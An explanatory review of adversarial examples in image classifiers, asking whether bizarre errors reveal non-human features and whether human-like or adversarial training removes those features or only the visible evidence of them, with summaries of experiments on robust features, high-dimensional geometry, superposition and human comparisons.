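# Bizarre errors as evidence of non-human features, and what human-like training does to that evidence

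## The argument and the terms it uses

Neural networks sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would make on the same input. Researchers treat these mistakes as evidence about what goes on inside a network, because a network that makes them is probably relying on something that people do not use. Training networks to behave more like people tends to make these mistakes rarer, but it may remove the evidence without removing the underlying difference between networks and people.

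The best-known mistakes of this sort come from image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. For example, an attacker can take a photograph of a bird that a classifier labels correctly, then darken some pixels and lighten others by amounts too small for anyone to notice, so that the classifier labels it "bicycle" with near-total confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a paper on defending classifiers, defines as an input that someone has "intentionally optimized to cause misclassification".

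The bird example seems to reveal more than a weak spot. In *Ironing out the Squiggles*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis (2024) describes the worry that the people who trained the classifier thought they had taught it to recognise birds, when it may have learned an oddly shaped set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. The two sets nearly coincide on ordinary photographs, so nobody notices until an attacker searches for images on which they differ.

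### Terms

Training sets a classifier's parameters, the many adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. The training loss is a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is for a given image. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. Training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and changes the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this over a very large number of labelled images.

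An attacker can use the same mathematics in reverse. As Davis explains, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. No single pixel has to move far. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 separate values, and tiny pushes to all of them, each chosen to raise the loss, add up.

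A feature is a pattern in the input that a network detects and uses to produce its output. The outline of a beak could be a feature, and so could a faint ripple in the pixel values that is more common in photographs of birds than in photographs of bicycles. The training loss depends only on the labels the network outputs, so it does not favour beaks over ripples. Davis cites experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues as striking evidence that networks do pick up useful patterns that people overlook.

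A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a network produces for an input, in practice a long list of numbers. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey by some thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, describes a network's behaviour as the product of two stages. The network first forms a representation of the input, and then a mapping, often just the last layer, turns that representation into an answer.

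Regularization means adding a term to the training loss that penalises something other than wrong answers. Engineers often penalise large parameter values, for instance, to discourage a network from memorising its training data. Human-like regularization uses the same device with people as the standard. The network pays a penalty for departing from human answers, from human judgments of which things are similar, or from the way people use the input:

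$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{human}}$$

Here $D_{\text{human}}$ measures the departure and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

Adversarial training is closely related to human-like training. The trainer runs the attack above during training and adjusts the parameters until the network labels the altered images correctly too. The loss includes no explicit comparison with people, but the training in effect requires the network to keep a label fixed wherever a person would. Davis describes the goal as bringing the network's category boundaries into line with human ones. For this reason, much of the discussion of human-like training has been about adversarial training.

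### The argument in five steps

Call a mistake that a competent person would not make on the same input an alien error. The argument then runs as follows.

1. A network that relies on different features from people will make some alien errors.
2. People see the alien errors and infer that the network's features differ from their own.
3. Human-like regularization makes alien errors rarer.
4. It can do this without removing the difference in features. Whatever difference remains after the training is the residual divergence.
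5. People therefore lose the visible evidence while its cause remains.

Step 2 infers a cause from its effect, and it can fail even if step 1 is true. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that when two systems behave differently, they must differ in their representations, in the mapping from representation to answer, or in both. So when a classifier labels a bird a bicycle, the error shows that it differs from a person somewhere, but not that it detects different patterns. It could detect the same patterns and weigh them differently.

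Step 2 also depends on human judgment. Davis points out that no program can certify an adversarial example, because a machine can only search for inputs with a high loss, and a person has to judge that the input still looks like a bird. Human judgments depend on conditions, so there is no sharp line around what counts as an alien error. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some networks resemble people who see an image only for a moment, but not people who can take their time. For most purposes, the fair comparison is with a person who has had time to look properly.

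The disputed claim is step 4. A penalty depends only on what its designers chose to measure. If they measure answers on a set of training images, any internal arrangement that produces human answers on those images will lower the penalty, whether or not it resembles the human arrangement. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs, quicksort and bubblesort, which follow different procedures but return the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the lists could not tell which program had run.

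Step 4 uses the word "can", so the argument shows only that a clean test can be weaker evidence of human features after human-like regularization. It doesn't show that a network with no alien errors must be hiding strange features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten networks with non-human features show an alien error during a round of testing, and that networks with human features never do. A clean test then cuts the odds that a network has non-human features to a tenth of what they were. If human-like regularization lowers the nine in ten to two in ten, a clean test cuts those odds to only eight-tenths of what they were.

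The five steps also don't establish that non-human features are dangerous. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that image models classify in somewhat non-human ways and takes their adversarial examples as a sign of this, but he denies that the models are therefore too unreliable to use. His position is compatible with all five steps, but it affects how worrying their conclusion should be.

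### Partial statements of the argument

No known paper introduced the whole argument. Its steps appear separately in forum threads and in passing remarks in research surveys, mostly from people who were discussing something else.

The oldest of these is a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, was commenting on a summary of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's research agenda. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent (the step-by-step lowering of the loss) could reach human-level ability given enough computing power, but he doubted that it would faithfully reproduce human judgment from examples that people had labelled. He expected "the kind of weird squiggles in the learned function that adversarial examples expose". Adversarial examples are special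 inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but get a label that nobody intended. He thought that no realistic amount of additional computing power would remove the squiggles, and he did not expect a competitive method without them to exist by the time people were trying to build human-level AI. He would still have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, a prominent researcher on adversarial examples, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could make good use of it.

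Christiano guessed in reply that labelling every small perturbation of a natural image correctly takes a larger network and more data than labelling most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether training could remove the squiggles, and in the passages Davis quotes neither asks whether it could hide them. Yudkowsky's wording allows for that possibility, since he spoke of squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence", and a network might have some that ordinary testers would never find. Christiano's prediction concerns outputs. A network that labelled every perturbed image correctly would confirm this prediction whatever features it used, so step 4 would be hardest to check if he were right. Six years later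 Davis, who calls his own eyes inexpert, leaned towards Christiano, because images that researchers had optimised to fool adversarially trained networks also changed people's judgments.

Step 4 appears more plainly in the comments under Davis's essay. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing LessWrong contributor, took adversarial examples to show that networks have a different inductive bias from people, meaning a different tendency to settle on some solutions over others. His reasons were that networks put too much weight on pixel-level detail and still answer confidently when that detail conflicts with the overall shape. Adversarial training struck him as "merely patching symptoms", since it might only teach a network to play down specific features without fixing the underlying problem. Dai presented this as an impression from a video lecture on robustness and reported no experiment.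 His claim is milder than it first sounds, because a network that plays down some of its odd features has changed a little inside. The remaining difference from people would then be whatever the training did not change.

Dai also objected that an adversarial trainer has to decide in advance which alterations the attacker may make, and has to assume that every image the attacker can make from a labelled one deserves the same label. This is reasonable for faint changes to pixels, but Dai could not see how to do it for a powerful system that searches the whole range of possible situations for ones that score well. Asking people to label arbitrary situations would be slow and expensive, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

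One commenter replied that the point about pixel-level detail applied only to convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image with small filters) and not to very large models. The commenter cited shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different answers. A very large vision model, ViT-22B, had reached 87 percent, against 96 percent for people. Someone then asked whether size alone had produced this, or whether researchers had deliberately adjusted training and design to close a gap for which they now had a benchmark. The answer came closer to the full argument than anything else in the thread. Adversarial examples still exist in such models, the commenter wrote, but "they'll look less weird to you because of the shape bias". The commenter did not mean this as a warning, but expected network vision and human vision to grow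 more alike with scale and regarded the remaining mistakes as normal for any system whose inductive bias does not quite match ours.

The clearest forerunner of step 5 is *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*, a forum post that uses GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, as its example of a capable model. Its author argues that companies make their chatbots seem human by giving them a human name, a messaging window, a steady tone and an apology after each mistake, and that blunders are one of the few things that disrupt this impression. GPT-4's "dumb mistakes" let people see how brittle it was. The author fears that once glaring mistakes become rare, most users will forget about them and rely on the systems more than they should. The proposed remedies include an interface that shows a model's settings and hidden instructions, an assistant that abruptly switches personality,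 and a model that excels in a field but deliberately makes mistakes in it.

One commenter objected that most of these schemes would make models seem stranger than they are, and that an honest demonstration would use things models do badly, such as counting characters. Another denied that language models are very alien, because brains and artificial networks both learn through many small local updates. The author replied that being alien is different from feeling alien. A system is alien if it could sometimes behave as no human would, even if talking to it usually feels normal. For example, the chatbots of the time could write a good essay but couldn't count the words in a sentence, which any human who can write a good essay can do.

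The post supports step 5 but not steps 3 and 4, because the mistakes it describes fade as models improve in general, without training towards human behaviour. It also defines alienness by how a model could behave, whereas the five steps concern features. On the post's definition, an odd feature that could not cause a mistake on any input would not count as alien. Features matter because nobody can test every input, and a feature that causes no trouble in testing may cause some later.

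Academic work has come close to this argument. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that shape and texture go together so regularly in natural photographs that the pairing may mask how far people and networks rely on different features. They also say that one risk of making representations more human-like is that people may find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's. They do not connect the two remarks. One reason nobody did so earlier may be that, as *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes, researchers have mostly studied either internal representations or observable behaviour and have neglected the relation between them.

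### Two opposing views

Some opponents reject step 4. They hold that training a network to behave like people really changes its features, so the odd errors disappear because their cause is gone. This is plausible because what a system learns to output also shapes its representations, as Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves say. Davis's reading of the adversarial training results leans toward this view.

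Others reject step 2 because they think alien errors were always weak evidence of non-human features. Even Ilyas and colleagues, whose work ties adversarial examples to features, grant in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network's vulnerability can also arise from what they call "bugs", such as overfitting to a limited sample or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If many alien errors have causes like these, people who stop seeing them lose little evidence about the network's features.

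The two objections are hard to combine. Anyone who takes the disappearance of odd errors as proof that the features have changed assumes that errors are a good guide to features, which the second objection denies. An opponent who wants to hold both needs evidence about the features that does not come from counting errors.

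## What a bizarre error shows about a network's features

It is hard to get evidence about a classifier's features other than by counting its errors, because nobody can read off from its parameters which patterns it uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, got some indirectly. They built training sets that contained only certain kinds of pattern, then checked what a new network could learn from each. Their results give the best reason to think that bizarre errors come from features people do not use.

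### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks could be a feature, and so could the strength of a faint ripple in the pixels. They start with the case of two classes, where the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and rescale each feature so that it averages zero over the data and has a variance of one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive number $\rho$, if

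$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a feature for which the product has a high average predicts the label well.

An attacker can change the input, however. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make to $x$. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the attacker has made the most damaging change in that set:

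$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but its average falls below zero under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that furriness and the ripple both average 0.5 on ordinary photographs, and that an unnoticeable change can shift furriness by 0.1 and the ripple by 1.2. Under attack, furriness still averages 0.4, but the ripple averages −0.7, so it points to the wrong class.

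In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the sum. Ordinary training gives weight to the ripple as readily as to the fur, while adversarial training penalizes weight on the ripple.

These definitions account for human eyesight only indirectly, through the set $\Delta(x)$, which researchers limit to changes too small for people to notice or care about. This is a rough substitute, so a robust feature is not necessarily one that people use. For example, a slight difference in overall colour between two classes of photograph could survive every change in $\Delta(x)$ even if no person uses it to tell the classes apart.

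### Training on labels that look wrong

The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. To test whether vulnerability comes from patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a classifier adversarially to make it robust. For each training photograph, they then took an unrelated photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because the starting photographs had nothing to do with the labels, this kept the patterns that the robust classifier responds to and scrambled most of the others. They built a comparison set in the same way using an ordinary classifier, then trained new networks on each set without attacks.

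| How the network learned | Ordinary test images | Under attack of size 0.25 | Under attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, set built from the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, set built from the ordinary classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

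The attack size is the total distance an attacker may move an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network trained without attacks still resisted many of them when its training images lacked the patterns a robust classifier ignores. It resisted much less than an adversarially trained network does, partly because the constructed images differ from real photographs. But a comparison set built by the same procedure gave almost no resistance, so the procedure itself cannot explain the gain.

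Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for a network to learn to classify unaltered photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier, then picked a different label for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier labelled the photograph "cat", and recorded "cat" as its label. A person looking through the finished set would have found dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs, and could hardly have seen the changes to the pixels. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

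With randomly chosen targets, the new network labelled 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. A network trained on the original set scored 95.3 percent. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and fish, the new network scored 87.9 percent and the one trained on the original set scored 96.6 percent. The accuracy expected from guessing is harder to state for this set, because 118 of the 203 narrower classes that make up the nine groups are dogs.

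They also tried a harsher version with fixed targets, in which every dog was labeled "frog", every frog "horse" and so on. A network that learned these labels from the visible content would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on Restricted ImageNet, so it must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, even though an easier, more visible pattern also predicted the training labels.

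If the alterations had been meaningless, the network could have memorised them but would have learned nothing that helped with real photographs. The patterns that push a classifier towards labelling a dog "cat" must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats. On this account, the network detects real information about cats that people do not.

Gabriel Goh measured how much visible information about the target class might have leaked into the alterations, and found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from it in the random version. The fixed-target version largely avoids this problem, because any leak there would have to outweigh a much stronger visible signal for the wrong class. Eric Wallace objected that the second network was only copying the first, whose knowledge reached it through the labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that the second network could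 only have copied non-robust features, because nothing else in the altered images matched the labels.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) later applied the relabelling procedure to five collections of medical images. A trained radiologist would see unchanged images with the wrong diagnosis attached. The paper found that useful nonrobust features are common in medical images too.

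### Errors without hidden patterns

The main rival account attributes bizarre errors to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, combined with a fit that is very good but not perfect. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task with no hidden patterns. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. Only the distance from the centre matters, and the researchers know the right answer for every point.

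"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack then moved a point along its own sphere in whatever direction raised the loss, so the point's true class could not change. The attack found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

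This happens because almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole. Imagine that all of a classifier's errors sit in one round cap about a pole and cover 1 percent of the surface. On an ordinary three-dimensional globe that cap is a small patch, far from most places. In 500 dimensions the cap has to stretch almost to the equator before it contains 1 percent of the surface, so it comes close to nearly every point. No other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average. Gilmer and colleagues turn this into a bound:

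$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, $d(E)$ the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest of them, $p$ the accuracy, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The bound holds for any classifier. With 500 dimensions, the approximation gives an average distance of about 0.10 for a classifier that gets one point in a hundred wrong and about 0.21 for one that gets one in a million wrong, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the distance.

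What goes wrong inside is easier to see in a simpler network, which squares its inputs and in effect compares a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates with a threshold. It makes no errors if every weight lies between about 0.59 and 1. After the network trained on a million points, more than 300 of the weights lay outside that range, but it still made no errors on 20 million test points because the weights that were too high and too low cancelled out. When it trained on 50 million points instead, every weight fell within the range and its remaining errors disappeared.

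On this account the network uses the right quantities with the wrong weights, and its errors occur where the training data did not correct them. It detects nothing that people miss. The two accounts overlap a little, though. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62 percent of its input and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ points. Such a classifier uses different features from someone who looks at the whole input, but only because it leaves some of the input out.

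They are cautious about extending the result to real images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images and had an average distance of 6.59. The errors of a real network with a slightly lower error rate had an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone does not force errors to lie that close. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial training produces fairly robust classifiers for photographs, which a purely geometric barrier would not allow.

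The relabelling experiment is more direct evidence that geometry doesn't fully explain these errors. If the attack had only moved each photograph into a nearby region that the classifier fitted badly, a network trained on the results would have learned where those regions were, which would not have helped it recognise cats.

But some alien errors probably are pockets of this kind, as Ilyas and colleagues grant. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. His examples do not fool other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such errors "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should separate them from errors that exploit real patterns.

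The most practical way to separate them is to test whether an error transfers, meaning that the same altered image also fools networks trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target relabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that the same images fool different networks because the networks learned the same patterns from the data.

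### Features that share neurons

A third account, which has drawn attention since 2025, is that the errors come from how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap usually causes little interference, because only a few features are active for any one input.

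An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hundred unrelated features each overlap slightly with the direction for "wheel", so raising any one of them by one unit raises "wheel" by a tenth of a unit. If the attacker raises all hundred by a tenth of a unit, each change is negligible, but "wheel" goes up by a full unit. The alteration would look like noise if magnified, because it combines a hundred features unrelated to wheels.

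Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), argue that superposition, in which features overlap on shared neurons, is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Their account would also explain why neurons in adversarially trained networks are easier for people to interpret, since with less overlap each neuron represents fewer features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability in synthetic settings, where the researchers control the amount of overlap. It also proposes that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps.

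If this account is right, a bizarre error is weaker evidence of non-human features than the geometric account suggests. Even if every feature in the network were one that people recognise, such as beaks, wheels and fur, the network could still call a bird a bicycle because it stores those features in a non-human way.

The evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is still thin for full-sized networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an estimate of features per dimension correlates with vulnerability at about 0.99 and falls under adversarial training. It also warns that a formula for the best attack does not prove that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that some of the evidence from deep networks consists of correlations with interference in the final layer, with no test on features recovered from earlier layers.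 The superposition account also has to explain why alterations made up of unrelated features would teach a new network about real cats. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* offers its account as a complement to explanations based on data, which seems the fairest reading as of late 2026. Nobody has yet measured what share of ordinary adversarial examples each cause accounts for.

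### Real information or artefact

Even if a network detects a pattern that people miss, the pattern need not belong to the objects in the photograph. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that some non-robust features are processing artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world, as lens flares do.

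His most useful example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot marks where the jump is, but the sum's value there is wrong. Someone who knows how the overshoot arises can use it to find the jump without mistaking it for part of the signal.

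Buckner does not think that all non-robust features are like this. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and detect colour differences that most people cannot, and nobody calls those differences unreal. He suggests that networks may do well at predicting how proteins fold because they track complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. He thinks researchers should find out where a particular non-robust feature comes from before they discard it or rely on it.

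The relabelling experiment cannot settle this, because an artefact that predicts the label would pass that test as easily as a real property of cats. Another test is to change how networks learn. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), work from 2023 argued that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labels. If that holds up, it favours Buckner's artefact account over Ilyas and colleagues' view that the patterns belong to the data. Either way, people don't use these features, so an error that depends on one is still evidence that the network differs from people.

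### Whether people make the same mistakes

An error counts as alien only if people would not make it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make the same errors as networks. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then made adversarial images against all ten at once. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern to cut off further processing. The viewers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

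The alterations were large enough to notice, at 32 or 40 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, but someone with time to look would still see the same thing in the picture. In some trials neither answer was right. For example, viewers might have to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they picked the class the attacker intended significantly more than half the time. In other trials the right answer was available, and 29 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs did worse on altered images than on clean ones. To check that the alterations were not merely degrading the picture, the researchers also flipped them upside down before adding them. Of the same 35 people, 22 did worse with the alteration the right way up than with it flipped.

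So people share some of the networks' sensitivities, at least when they see an image only briefly. But the effect is small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, note that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, while networks mislabelled the altered images with high confidence. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that when people have more time, feedback connections in the brain protect them. The networks they attacked lack these connections. If so, people and networks differ partly in how they process features after detecting them.

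Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time and a different task. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Five of the eight experiments used "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as everyday objects. Across all eight experiments, with 1,800 online participants, large majorities did better than chance. The result barely changed in one experiment where they didn't mention machines and just asked "What is this?"

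Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected to Zhou and Firestone's way of summarising them. When there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Participants who guessed without seeing the images would show 45 percent agreement by that method. The last two columns below give the average share of images on which people matched the machine and the share expected from guessing.

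| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.18% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.59% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.12% | 2.08% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 9.96% | 2.08% |
| Images like television static, 8 choices | 81% | 28.97% | 12.5% |
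| Altered handwritten digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16% | 11.11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73.49% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 83% | 59.55% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half the images. The agreement came largely from a few images, including one that the network labeled a chain-link fence and that looked like one.

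Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they replaced the random wrong labels with labels that shared some visible trait with the picture. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano" with over 99 percent confidence, choosing from a thousand labels, and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement between people and the network fell from 49.8 percent with random labels to 28.5 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. In another experiment, they generated new static-like images with a standard method, and people did no better than chance on any of them. They also collected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks agreed on such an image over 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent of the time.

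Dujmović and colleagues make the stronger case about how much people and networks agree. People seem to make educated guesses from colour and outline, and those guesses fail when the wrong answers are chosen cleverly. But Zhou and Firestone make a good point about what bizarre errors mean. They compare the network to someone who sees a dog in a cloud. The person can say that the cloud looks like a dog without being one, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list. Some errors that seem alien may come from that restriction.

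They also doubt that invisible alterations reveal much about object recognition. In the famous example of a panda that a network relabels as a gibbon, the change to each pixel is too small for an ordinary image file to store, so no viewer could respond to it, whatever features they used. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of human eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual viewing angle.

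### Errors that need no attacker

Errors that occur without an attacker avoid many of these complications. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images in which shape and texture point to different answers, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat". Networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, tend to follow the texture. Nobody tuned these images to a weak spot in a particular network, and people can see both cues, so neither pockets of bad fit nor limits of eyesight can explain the result. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a version of ImageNet without the texture information coped better with some kinds of image damage.

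The error shows that networks weigh the two cues differently from people, but not that they detect anything people can't, since people see the elephant skin and choose to disregard it. There is also no fact about what an elephant-skinned cat really is, so "cat" is the right answer only because people give it.

*Natural Jammers* identifies a set of ordinary, unaltered test photographs on which standard networks make errors and adversarially trained networks do better. It attributes the standard networks' failures to non-robust features. The paper is from October 2026 and needs replication. If the finding holds up, non-robust features can cause mistakes in normal use, even when nobody is attacking the system.

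### Which errors are strong evidence

A bizarre error is strong evidence of non-human features when the altered input that caused it also fools separately trained networks, and when a new network can learn something true about ordinary inputs by training on such altered ones. A poor fit in one network would explain neither result. Superposition might explain why the same alteration fools several networks, so the cautious conclusion is that networks respond to patterns people do not use, though each pattern may be either a feature or a by-product of how the network stores other features.

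Errors on conflict images, and on images with altered colour or pose, are strong evidence of a different kind. People can see everything that sways the network in these images and still answer differently, so the errors show that people and the network rely on different features. The errors also occur across many images, which makes a fluke unlikely.

An error is weak evidence of non-human features if it takes a long search to find and other networks don't share it. In Gilmer and colleagues' spheres task, even a network that uses the right quantities makes such errors. A single mistake on a nonsense picture is also weak evidence, because such pictures have no right answer and some do resemble their labels. A large set of these mistakes is much stronger evidence if people guess at chance on the pictures and networks agree with each other.

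Sorting errors this way requires experiments that the person who notices one has usually not done. Someone who sees a classifier call a bird a bicycle cannot tell by looking whether other networks would make the same mistake, or whether a new network could learn anything about bicycles from the pattern that caused it.

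## How networks are trained to behave more like people

Better accuracy has not reliably made networks err like people. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared sixteen image classifiers with human viewers. On three of the four kinds of image they tried, AlexNet, a network from 2012, made errors about as human-like as those of its more accurate successors. Muttenthaler and colleagues report in their survey that more accurate object-recognition models often agree less with human judgments. Researchers who want human-like behaviour therefore train for it directly.

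Most methods use human-like regularization, which adds to the task loss a penalty for differing from people, giving $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\text{human}}$. Increasing $\lambda$ may lower the penalty but also reduce accuracy somewhat. The methods differ mainly in what the penalty compares, which can be the network's answers, the similarities among its internal representations, or the parts of the input that influence it. Some methods add no separate term and instead build the human standard into the training data or the task loss.

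### Measuring shared errors

Designers tend to report success on whatever their own penalty measured, so a common yardstick helps. For image classifiers the usual one is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues compute from a record of whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose observers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$. If their errors were unrelated, they would still both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

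$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Write $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share on which they actually match. Error consistency is then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Social scientists use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between raters. It is 1 when two observers always succeed and fail together, and 0 when they match no more often than chance.

If two observers are each right 90 percent of the time and respond independently, both will be right on 81 percent of images and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will match on 82 percent by chance. If they match on 91 percent, they have covered half of the 18 points between chance and perfect agreement, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the probability that one copies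 the other's result instead of responding independently. In this example, an observer who copies half the time and matches on 82 percent of the rest matches on 91 percent overall.

Geirhos and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of 0.331 between pairs of people on images whose shape and texture conflict. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

Part of that gap comes from accuracy alone. Two observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ can both be right or both be wrong on at most $1 - |p_i - p_j|$ of the images. The right answer on a conflict image is its shape, so the ten people in the experiment averaged about 78 percent and ResNet-50 scored 18 percent. These accuracies cap $\kappa$ at about 0.12, and ResNet-50 reached more than half of that. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes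 the low consistency between people and networks partly to their different accuracies.

A bigger problem for studying bizarre errors is that $\kappa$ ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a lorry, $\kappa$ counts that as agreement. Training can therefore raise $\kappa$ while the mistakes stay just as bizarre. And if a network makes no mistakes in a test, its $\kappa$ with any person who makes some is exactly 0, so $\kappa$ is uninformative once training has removed the network's errors.

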